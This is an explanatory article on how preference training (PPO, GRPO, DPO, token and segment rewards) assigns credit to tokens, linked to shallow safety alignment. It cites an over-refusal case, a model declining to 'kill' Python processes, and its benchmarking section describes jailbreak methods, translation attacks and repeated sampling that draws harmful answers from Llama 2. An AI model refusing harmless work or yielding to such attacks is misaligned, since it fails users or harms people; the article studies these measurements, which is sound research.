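# Where in a response alignment training acts: credit assignment, shallow alignment and behaviour that lasts

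## How a language model writes a response and how preference training changes it

In preference training, people, or models standing in for them, compare responses, and an algorithm then makes a language model more likely to produce the preferred kind. This is a large part of why chat assistants answer questions helpfully and decline dangerous requests. The comparison usually covers a whole response, but the model writes one token (a unit of text, often part of a word) at a time, and training can change a response only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. The algorithm therefore has to turn a judgement of the whole response into changes at particular positions in it. Some researchers study how to divide a score among the parts of a response. Others compare models before and after training to see where they differ. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment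 Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment.

### One token at a time

Given a prompt and whatever the response contains so far, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product with one factor per token:

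$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it.

A model might answer the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with three tokens, "It", "is" and "Paris". In this example, which uses invented numbers and leaves out the end marker, the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" a probability of 0.8 after "It", and "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "It is". The response then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Training works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02.

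A base model, by contrast, has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that such a model may continue this question with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. If the base model gives "It" a probability of only 0.01 but gives the other two tokens the same probabilities as the first model does, the response has probability 0.0072. That is fifty times less than under the first model, and all of the difference comes from the first token.

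Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already written, and the procedure never goes back to revise those tokens. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes writing as a series of choices in which the current state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and each choice only adds a token to that state. If the first token had been "Lyon", the model would compute the next probabilities for a text that begins with "Lyon", and "Paris" would become likely again only as part of a correction. The computation is the same whether the model sampled the earlier tokens or someone else supplied them.

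A token's position in the response is separate from depth in the network. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes every token through the same stack of layers, whether it is the first token or the thousandth. Qi and colleagues use "deep" alignment to mean alignment that reaches late positions in the response, not late layers.

### The training stages

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first after the base model. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses, using the same loss as before:

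$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The sum covers only response tokens because developers mask out the prompt so that the model does not learn to imitate users. For "It is Paris", the loss is 1.02 under the first model above and 4.93 under the base model. Nearly all of what the base model has to learn from this example concerns "It".

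The next stage needs a measure of quality. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r$ that agrees with their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected one $y_r$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

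$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that annotators prefer the first response 73% of the time, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Lambert explains that in the standard design, the network computes the score from its internal state at the last token, so a response of any length gets a single number.

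Reinforcement learning then has the model write responses of its own and pushes it towards those that score well. Left alone, this would soon exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage began:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

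$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

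The same paper introduced a way to do without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. One can solve this for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and the prompt term cancels, because both responses share the prompt. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. Let $\rho(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response, meaning the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. Then the loss is

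$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)]\big)$$

Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. As Lambert notes, the loss depends only on the gap between the two, and in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected response's falling faster.

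Developers now combine these basic pieces in longer recipes. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) with one round each of fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Training for reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 added large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In several 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then distil them into one.

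### Where the reward goes and where the behaviour changes

The stages look rather different on paper, but Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, write the update for all of them in one form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The coefficient $c_t$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the token at position $t$. In supervised fine-tuning, $c_t$ is 1 for every token, so all tokens in a good demonstration are treated as equally good. Equal treatment is harder to justify once a response has a score, because a response with one false sentence may be fine in all the others. Credit assignment means deciding how much each part of a response contributed to its score.

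The parts can be of several sizes. The largest is the whole response, which is what annotators judge and ordinary reward models score. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, object that feedback this sparse makes training noisier and requires more samples. The smallest is the single token, which they think is too fine. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 contains tokens like "Brit" and "cod", whose contribution nobody can assess before seeing what comes next. They use segments instead, which are short runs of tokens such as phrases. In mathematics and other reasoning tasks, the natural unit is the step. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, whereas an outcome reward scores only the finished response or its final answer.

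The model's behaviour does not necessarily change at the position where the reward is attached. Rafailov and colleagues note that in standard practice the reward model treats the whole response as one decision and scores it at the last token, yet the optimisation proceeds token by token. A score given after "Paris" may have nearly all its effect on "It". A separate reward for every token does not guarantee a change at every position either, because a token that already has probability 0.99 has little room to increase. DPO attaches no reward to any position, but its log-ratios are sums over tokens, so one can see afterwards which tokens accounted for the difference.

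So the training algorithm is enough to answer the first question, but the second requires an experiment comparing the model before and after training. A finding that finer rewards improve a model's benchmark scores does not show which positions in the response changed, and a finding that only the opening of the response changed does not show that the reward was too coarse.

### Measuring change at one position

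The usual instrument for the second question is per-token KL divergence. Fix a prompt and a text, stop just before position $t$, and compare what the two models would write next:

$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The aligned model is the base model after training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards.

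Suppose the vocabulary had just two words, "Sorry" and "Sure". At the first position the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the base model 0.2 and 0.8. Then

$$D_1 = 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.8} = 1.35 - 0.21 = 1.15$$

with natural logarithms and rounding at the end. Two models that agree exactly have a divergence of zero. The order of the models matters too: with the base model first the result would be 1.36.

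Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, paired each with a harmful answer, and measured how far the two models diverged at each position in those answers. At position 20, they were therefore comparing the models after nineteen tokens of compliance, which the aligned model would seldom produce by itself. This is a sensible way to test whether training has changed what happens after a response has gone wrong, but it doesn't measure how the models differ in ordinary use.

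The penalty in reinforcement learning is, on average, the sum of the per-token divergences from the reference model along the responses that the model in training writes. It depends only on the total and sets no limit at any one position, so a model that moves a long way at the first position and hardly at all afterwards can receive the same penalty as one that moves a little at every position.

### Measuring refusal

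Divergence shows only that two models differ, so researchers look at finished responses to judge whether the difference is an improvement. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests on which an attack gets a harmful response. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the requests were. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Lambert recalls, for example, that in 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to help a user "kill" the Python processes on a server. These measures need to be read together, because a model that refused all requests, including harmless ones, would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

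The way responses are labelled as harmful or as refusals can affect a study's results more than the effect being studied. The simplest method is keyword matching. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a typical version, which counts a response of at least ten characters as a successful attack if it contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases and is not an error or a block from the provider. This method counts a response that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack. The first error is serious when studying where in a response alignment training acts, because a list of phrases cannot distinguish a response that refuses throughout from one that refuses only in its opening.

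Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight kinds of attack on three open models with 50 requests each. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model with written scoring instructions gave 2.7%. They read the final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they give no help.

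Judges that read for meaning also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with the majority verdicts of human annotators on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless by the human verdict. Three general chat models acting as judges generally raised fewer false alarms, but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. An attack success rate measured with the worst of them would be far too low. Neither type of judge is consistently stricter. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, a trained classifier found no successes for an attack that had a 37.3% success rate according to the model judge.

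The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts, since many studies count a request as a success if any one of several responses passes the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, which for $p = 0.01$ and 90 attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. With one response per request, no judge found any successes. With a hundred responses per request at an ordinary sampling setting, the model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and keyword matching found at least one for all of them, though some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. Because refusals are sampled from a distribution like any other response, one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse on the next attempt.

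## How one score for a whole response reaches individual tokens

In their survey, Wang and colleagues give a general update that multiplies the gradient at each position by a coefficient $c_t$. The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute $c_t$. REINFORCE, the oldest of them, uses the score itself, so if a response scores 9, then $c_t = 9$ at every position, whether or not the token there contributed to the score.

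This works on average, but it is very noisy. If all scores lie between 8 and 10, every sampled token gets a push upwards, and only small differences in the size of the push separate good responses from bad ones. Later algorithms therefore subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the score to expect. The baseline may depend on the prompt and the text so far, but not on the token that the model is about to pick. Subtracting it then leaves the average gradient as it was, because token probabilities always sum to one:

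$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\; b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The difference is an estimate of the token's advantage, which is how much better the token turned out than the model's average choice at that point.

### PPO: passing the score back from the last token

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the dominant algorithm in the first years of preference training. It starts from the reward model's single score at the last token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual set-up, in which each token also gets its own small penalty for moving away from the reference model. The following calculations leave out this penalty.

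To get the score back to earlier tokens, PPO trains a second network, the value model or critic. It estimates the score to expect from an unfinished response. Write $V_t$ for its estimate just before token $t$, and $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$, which is zero everywhere except at the end. The surprise at each token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

with $V_{T+1} = 0$, since nothing follows the last token. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the surprises from token $t$ onwards and shrinks the later ones by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each step:

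$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

Suppose first that the value model has learned nothing and gives the same estimate $V$ at every position. All the surprises are zero except the last, which is $r - V$, so the sum reduces to $A_t = \lambda^{T-t}(r - V)$. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places before the end gets $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of the final signal, and a token 500 places before the end gets less than one part in a hundred billion.

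The decay runs backwards from the end, so the signal would be weakest at the opening of a long response. Qi and colleagues found that safety training causes the largest changes in the opening, so this decay cannot explain why the changes are concentrated there.

A value model that has learned something changes the picture, because the surprises are no longer all at the end. Take a response of four tokens that earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The value is then the probability of success. In this invented case the second token is a mistake, and the response fails:

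| Token | Value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.50 | −0.59 | −0.60 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With $\lambda = 0$, each token before the last is credited only with the change in value it causes, so the first token gets credit for a good start even if the answer turns out bad. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel in the sum and leave $r - V_t$, the final reward minus the value estimate at that point, so the first token's credit also depends on what followed. Over many responses, its average credit equals the change in value it causes, but the credit from any single response is noisy. A small $\lambda$ reduces this noise but relies much more on the value model being right.

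PPO usually takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, so the model in training drifts away from the slightly older model that wrote them. To correct for this, PPO also multiplies each advantage by the ratio $w_t$ of the token's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. It drops the token from the update once the ratio has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours, typically by more than 20%. A token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.01 can therefore rise to about 0.012 before it drops out.

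### How good are the value estimates?

How well PPO assigns credit depends on the value model, and the evidence is not encouraging. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) examined why PPO failed on mathematics problems that need long written reasoning. Developers commonly start the value model from a copy of the reward model. But a reward model learns to score finished responses, and it tends to give low scores to text that breaks off early. The value model's estimates therefore rise as the response grows, simply because the text is more complete. PPO treats each rise as a better result than expected, and these rises add up most for the earliest tokens. In their experiments, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. They then trained the value model in advance on responses from a fixed model, and used $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets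 while keeping 0.95 for the language model. The score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested more directly whether value models can detect where a response goes wrong. They took responses to 64 mathematics problems and stopped each at nine points, a tenth of its length apart. From each point they had the model finish the response up to 128 times and counted the successes. This gives a good estimate of the true value, but it took 5.9 million continuations in all, far too much computation for ordinary training. In one response, a wrong claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the value model's estimate rose slightly. Overall, a standard value model got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early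 in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance.

Their remedy starts from Bayes' rule. If $V_t$ is the probability of success, then writing one more token changes the odds of success by a simple factor:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \frac{V_t}{1-V_t} \times \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid \text{failure})}$$

Here $P(y_t \mid \text{success})$ is the probability that the model writes this token at this point in a response that goes on to succeed. A token three times as common in successes as in failures moves the value from 0.5 to 0.75. This is a very clean definition of a token's credit. Wang, Li and colleagues built a value model that adds up one number per token on the log scale of these odds. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.5% to 45.9%.

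It is less clear that better credit for individual tokens explains the gain. When they trained both kinds of value model on responses from the same fixed language model, the new one got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard one with the same loss. That is only slightly better than chance, and it was measured over stretches of a tenth of a response, not single tokens. The new model's estimates were also closer to the true values overall, which makes them a better baseline even where the local changes are wrong.

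*VAPO* (2025) makes $\lambda$ depend on the length $T$ of the response, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$. The share of the final surprise that reaches the first token is then roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) compares this with fixed values of $\lambda$. Training with $\lambda = 0.99$ fitted the training problems fastest but then lost accuracy on held-out ones, while $\lambda = 1$ avoided this drop but learned slowly. The best compromise was the length-dependent version with $\alpha = 0.4$, which passes about 8% of the final surprise to the first token.

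### GRPO: one advantage for every token

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does away with the value model. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and the advantage of response $i$ compares its score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response gets this number. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token of the correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73, even in a false step that the model later corrected. Each token of the three wrong answers has an advantage of −0.58, including those in correct steps. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. DeepSeek trained R1 this way.

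Every token in a response gets the same advantage, but its weight depends on the length of the response. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, which produces the factor $1/T$ in the general update. A token in a 1,000-token response therefore has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the effect depends on whether the answer is correct. The update raises the probability of each token more in a short correct answer than in a long one, and lowers it less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, so the model should learn to be brief when it is right and to ramble when it is wrong. They suggest that the averaging may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses during training, which many people had read as a sign of developing reasoning.

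Their version, Dr. GRPO, drops both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. They report that incorrect responses stopped growing ever longer, with no loss in reasoning performance. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, although it isn't part of PPO's definition. Those implementations included it before GRPO was published.

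*DAPO* (2025) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in the group then has the same weight, so a pattern that lowers the score is penalised as strongly in a long response as in a short one. The developers of OLMo 3 and Magistral, two model families from 2025, also divide by total tokens, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues.

When every token has equal weight, longer responses have more influence on the update. In a group with one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, the long one supplies 91% of the total weight, compared with half under GRPO. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) objects that wrong answers tend to be much longer than right ones, so updates that lower token probabilities outweigh those that raise them. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) describes both rules as biased. Under equal token weighting, the balance between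 good and bad responses depends on their lengths, while GRPO counts every response equally regardless of length.

These complaints are based on different standards. Dr. GRPO is better suited to following the gradient of the expected score, because that gradient is a plain sum over tokens with no division by length. But a plain sum doesn't guarantee a steady balance between encouragement and discouragement within a batch, which is the other standard. It is also unclear how much the length effect matters in practice. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that with GRPO's averaging, one small model's wrong answers were clearly longer than its right ones. This pattern alone doesn't show that the averaging caused the difference, because hard problems tend to lead to both longer attempts and more failures. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*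 (2026) describes the effect under GRPO as fairly minor, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in each step.

The same paper finds the effect more serious in GSPO, another variant from 2025. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio $w_t$ for each token, so one token can drop out of the update while its neighbours stay in. GSPO replaces these with a single ratio computed from the probability of the whole response, so all the tokens in a response stay in or drop out together. Far more tokens drop out as a result, and GSPO still divides by length. The ratio was the only part of GRPO's coefficient that varied from token to token, so in GSPO every token in a response has the same coefficient.

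Even when every token has the same advantage, the update acts mostly on the tokens that the model was unsure about, because likely tokens have little room to rise. Raising a token's logit, the raw number that the network turns into a probability, by a small amount raises the logarithm of that probability by only $1-p$ times as much, where $p$ is the current probability.

### DPO: one coefficient for a pair

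Direct preference optimization has no advantage to estimate, but its loss too comes down to a coefficient per token. Let $\rho_t$ be the log-ratio of the single token at position $t$, given the text before it. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ in that loss is the sum of these, so

$$\beta\,\rho(y) = \beta\rho_1 + \beta\rho_2 + \dots + \beta\rho_T$$

Each term looks like a reward for one token. Suppose the reference model gives "It" a probability of 0.01, the trained model gives it 0.5, and both models give "is" the same probability and "Paris" the same probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the three terms are 0.39, 0 and 0.

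The gradient does not treat the tokens so differently. Differentiating the loss for one pair gives the update

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_r) - \rho(y_c)]\big)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})\right]$$

The factor in front has the same size for every token of the pair, with a plus sign for the chosen response and a minus sign for the rejected one. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero and the factor is $\beta/2$, or 0.05 in the example. Once the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 20, the factor has fallen to about 0.012. If a rejected response has a single bad sentence, training therefore pushes down its good sentences by the same factor as the bad one.

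In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO nevertheless has a consistent reading as a token-level method. Suppose that every token has some reward $r_t$ of its own, and that annotators choose between responses by the Bradley–Terry model applied to the totals. Let $V^*_t$ be the best total that any model could expect from position $t$ onwards, after subtracting the penalty for leaving the reference model. The optimal model's log-ratio at each token, $\rho^*_t$, then satisfies

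$$\beta\,\rho^*_t = r_t + V^*_{t+1} - V^*_t$$

The right-hand side has the same form as PPO's surprise $\delta_t$, with the best possible value in place of a learned estimate. When we sum over the response, every $V^*$ except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and leave the total reward minus $V^*_1$. Since $V^*_1$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels as in the original derivation, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

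The proof shows that, whatever token-level rewards lie behind the preferences, some language model has log-ratios that imply the same preferences and the same best behaviour. It does not show that training recovers the rewards themselves. Suppose we add $\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$ to the reward at each token, where $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far. The additions cancel in the total in the same way as the values did, so we cannot tell from preferences whether a reward of 1 comes all at the end or is spread across the tokens.

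The second gap, which matters more for where behaviour changes, is that the loss does not determine how a response's log-ratio is divided among its tokens. Real data contain a few responses per prompt, and the loss depends only on their totals. If the data fixed the total reward of every possible response, the optimal model would be unique, and so would its log-ratio at each token. Suppose training has lowered the log-ratio of a harmful, rejected response of 20 tokens to −6. The loss is the same whether the first token takes the whole −6 or each token takes −0.3. After a harmful opening, the first model would carry on exactly as the reference model does, while the second would make each further token of that response about a quarter less likely. The gradients determine which of these models training moves towards, and in some theoretical work they fade after the opening words.

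Rafailov and colleagues examined what one trained model had learned. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, raised the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and turned the entry-level job into a management one. The per-token log-ratios changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is a good result for a method that receives feedback only on whole responses, but they present it as a qualitative example from a 2.8-billion-parameter model and call for larger studies.

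### When both probabilities move the same way

Rafailov and colleagues use a short calculation to partly explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. Averaged over responses that the reference model writes, the log-ratio $\rho(y)$ equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the reference model. This average starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the models differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, in which case the log-ratio of the chosen responses must fall on average.

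Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, found a more general cause, which they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_c - g_r$, so for a small step the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta_c \approx C\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta_r \approx C\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

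where $C$ is positive and contains the step size and the shared coefficient. The inner product $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ is large when the changes to the weights that favour one response also favour the other. With squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen response changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of $C$. The gap between them has widened by 3, just as the loss demands, and both have become less likely. If the lengths are the other way round, both become more likely, which is worse when the rejected response is an unsafe one. In training runs on summaries, both probabilities fell for a Llama 3 model, while for a Mistral model both tended to rise, especially towards the end.

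The inner product tends to be large when the two responses share much of their text. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues work out the case of two responses that differ in a single token, in a simplified model where training adjusts the token probabilities directly:

- Before the difference, the chosen response's tokens do not change. Both responses contain the same tokens after the same text, so the push upwards and the push downwards cancel exactly.
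- At the difference, the chosen token becomes more likely, as intended.
- After the difference, the chosen response's tokens become less likely. The same words get a push upwards after one text and a push downwards after a nearly identical one. Here the proof assumes that the model already finds these words at least as likely after the chosen token as after the rejected one.

So a coefficient that is the same for every token can produce changes of opposite sign at different positions. The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to label the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the correct one rose. When both responses also included the word "sentiment", it fell, and with a longer shared ending it fell further. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions,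 while those for many of the shared words were nearly the same. However, the probability of the chosen response fell in the runs with shared endings even though the inner product never became large enough for the formulas to predict this. The researchers attributed the mismatch to their approximation, which holds only for small steps.

A refusal and a harmful answer usually diverge at the first token. For such a pair, the analysis implies that training would move the first token in the intended direction. It supports much weaker conclusions about later tokens, because the proof relies on text that the two responses no longer share.

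Several variants of DPO add a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tried four of them, and that probability rose under all four. They also propose scaling the two gradients to equal length, which would let the probability of the chosen response rise and that of the rejected one fall in the same step. Another of their proposals is to apply the loss only to the tokens that make the difference between the two responses. This requires a way to find those tokens, such as a learned reward for each token or segment.

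## Rewards for single tokens and for segments

Annotators normally judge whole responses, so rewarding single tokens or segments requires either collecting more detailed judgements or finding a way to divide the existing ones.

### People mark the errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the errors in a model's answers to factual questions. Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement. The researchers therefore assigned rewards at the level where annotators could agree. One reward model scored each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, a second scored each sentence for factual errors, and a third scored the whole answer for missing information. The first two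 gave +1 or −1 at the end of each unit they scored. The researchers then used PPO to train the language model on these rewards.

Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators preferred the new model's answer overall in 30.5% of cases and the answer of a model trained on ordinary preferences in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The gain was small, and its cause is unclear because the two models differed in more than where the rewards were placed. The marked errors also gave more information. The ordinary reward model agreed with held-out human comparisons 57.2% of the time, while the reward model for missing information reached 70.9% on its own narrower question.

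A second experiment changed only the position. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming toxic, using an automatic toxicity score. One version received a single reward at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused:

$$r_k = \text{tox}(y_{1..k-1}) - \text{tox}(y_{1..k})$$

Here $y_{1..k}$ is the text up to the end of sentence $k$. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so both versions give a response the same total apart from a constant. Toxicity was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also reduced it faster. So the placement of a reward can matter even when its total does not change, at least for a small model writing at most 48 tokens.

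### Dividing an existing score

Nobody needs to mark anything if the ordinary reward model already contains clues about which tokens mattered. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took these clues from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Let $\alpha_t$ be the weight on token $t$ in the reward model's last layer when it computes the score $R$, rescaled so that the weights of the response tokens add up to one. The method, attention-based credit or ABC, gives each token

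$$\hat r_t = m\,\alpha_t R \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad \hat r_T = m\,\alpha_T R + (1-m)R$$

where $m$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the score to spread. With $m = 1$, a score of 2 and weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the three tokens receive 0.2, 1.4 and 0.4.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best possible model under the new rewards is also the best under the old ones, and they report faster and more stable training. The proof is not evidence that attention finds the right tokens, because it holds for any division of the score that keeps each response's total the same, even a random one. It also covers only the best possible model, not the steps PPO takes to find it. PPO credits a token only with rewards from its own position onwards, so if attention put the whole score on the first token, the later tokens would get no credit for a score they contributed to.

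*SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance and replaces them with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. A segment's share is the average change in the reward model's score when that segment is added, taken over every possible order of adding the segments. This definition is more principled, but it requires many extra calls to the reward model.

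*RED* (2024) applies to every token the method Wu and colleagues used for sentences. A token's reward is the reward model's score for the text including that token, minus its score for the text before it. These rewards depend only on what the model has written so far, which avoids the problem with PPO above. With $\lambda = 1$, the rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to the final score minus the score before token $t$, so the method only supplies another baseline. With a smaller $\lambda$, training depends more on the scores for unfinished text, although reward models learn from finished responses. *RED* reports consistent improvements over a single reward per response in question answering, summarisation and a task that combines helpfulness with avoiding harm, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

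Token rewards can also come from a model already trained with DPO. Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such a model's per-token log-ratios as rewards in a later round of PPO. But the DPO loss does not determine how a response's log-ratio is divided among its tokens. In one example from *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), a DPO-trained model gave high rewards to some of the right tokens, but also to tokens in poor passages.

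Their own method uses GPT-4o to score every sentence of both responses for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. It then pairs the best sentences of the chosen response with the worst of the rejected one and applies a separate DPO loss to each pair, multiplying each sentence's log-ratio by its combined score. Ordinary DPO would push down the probability of a good sentence in a rejected response, but this method can avoid doing so.

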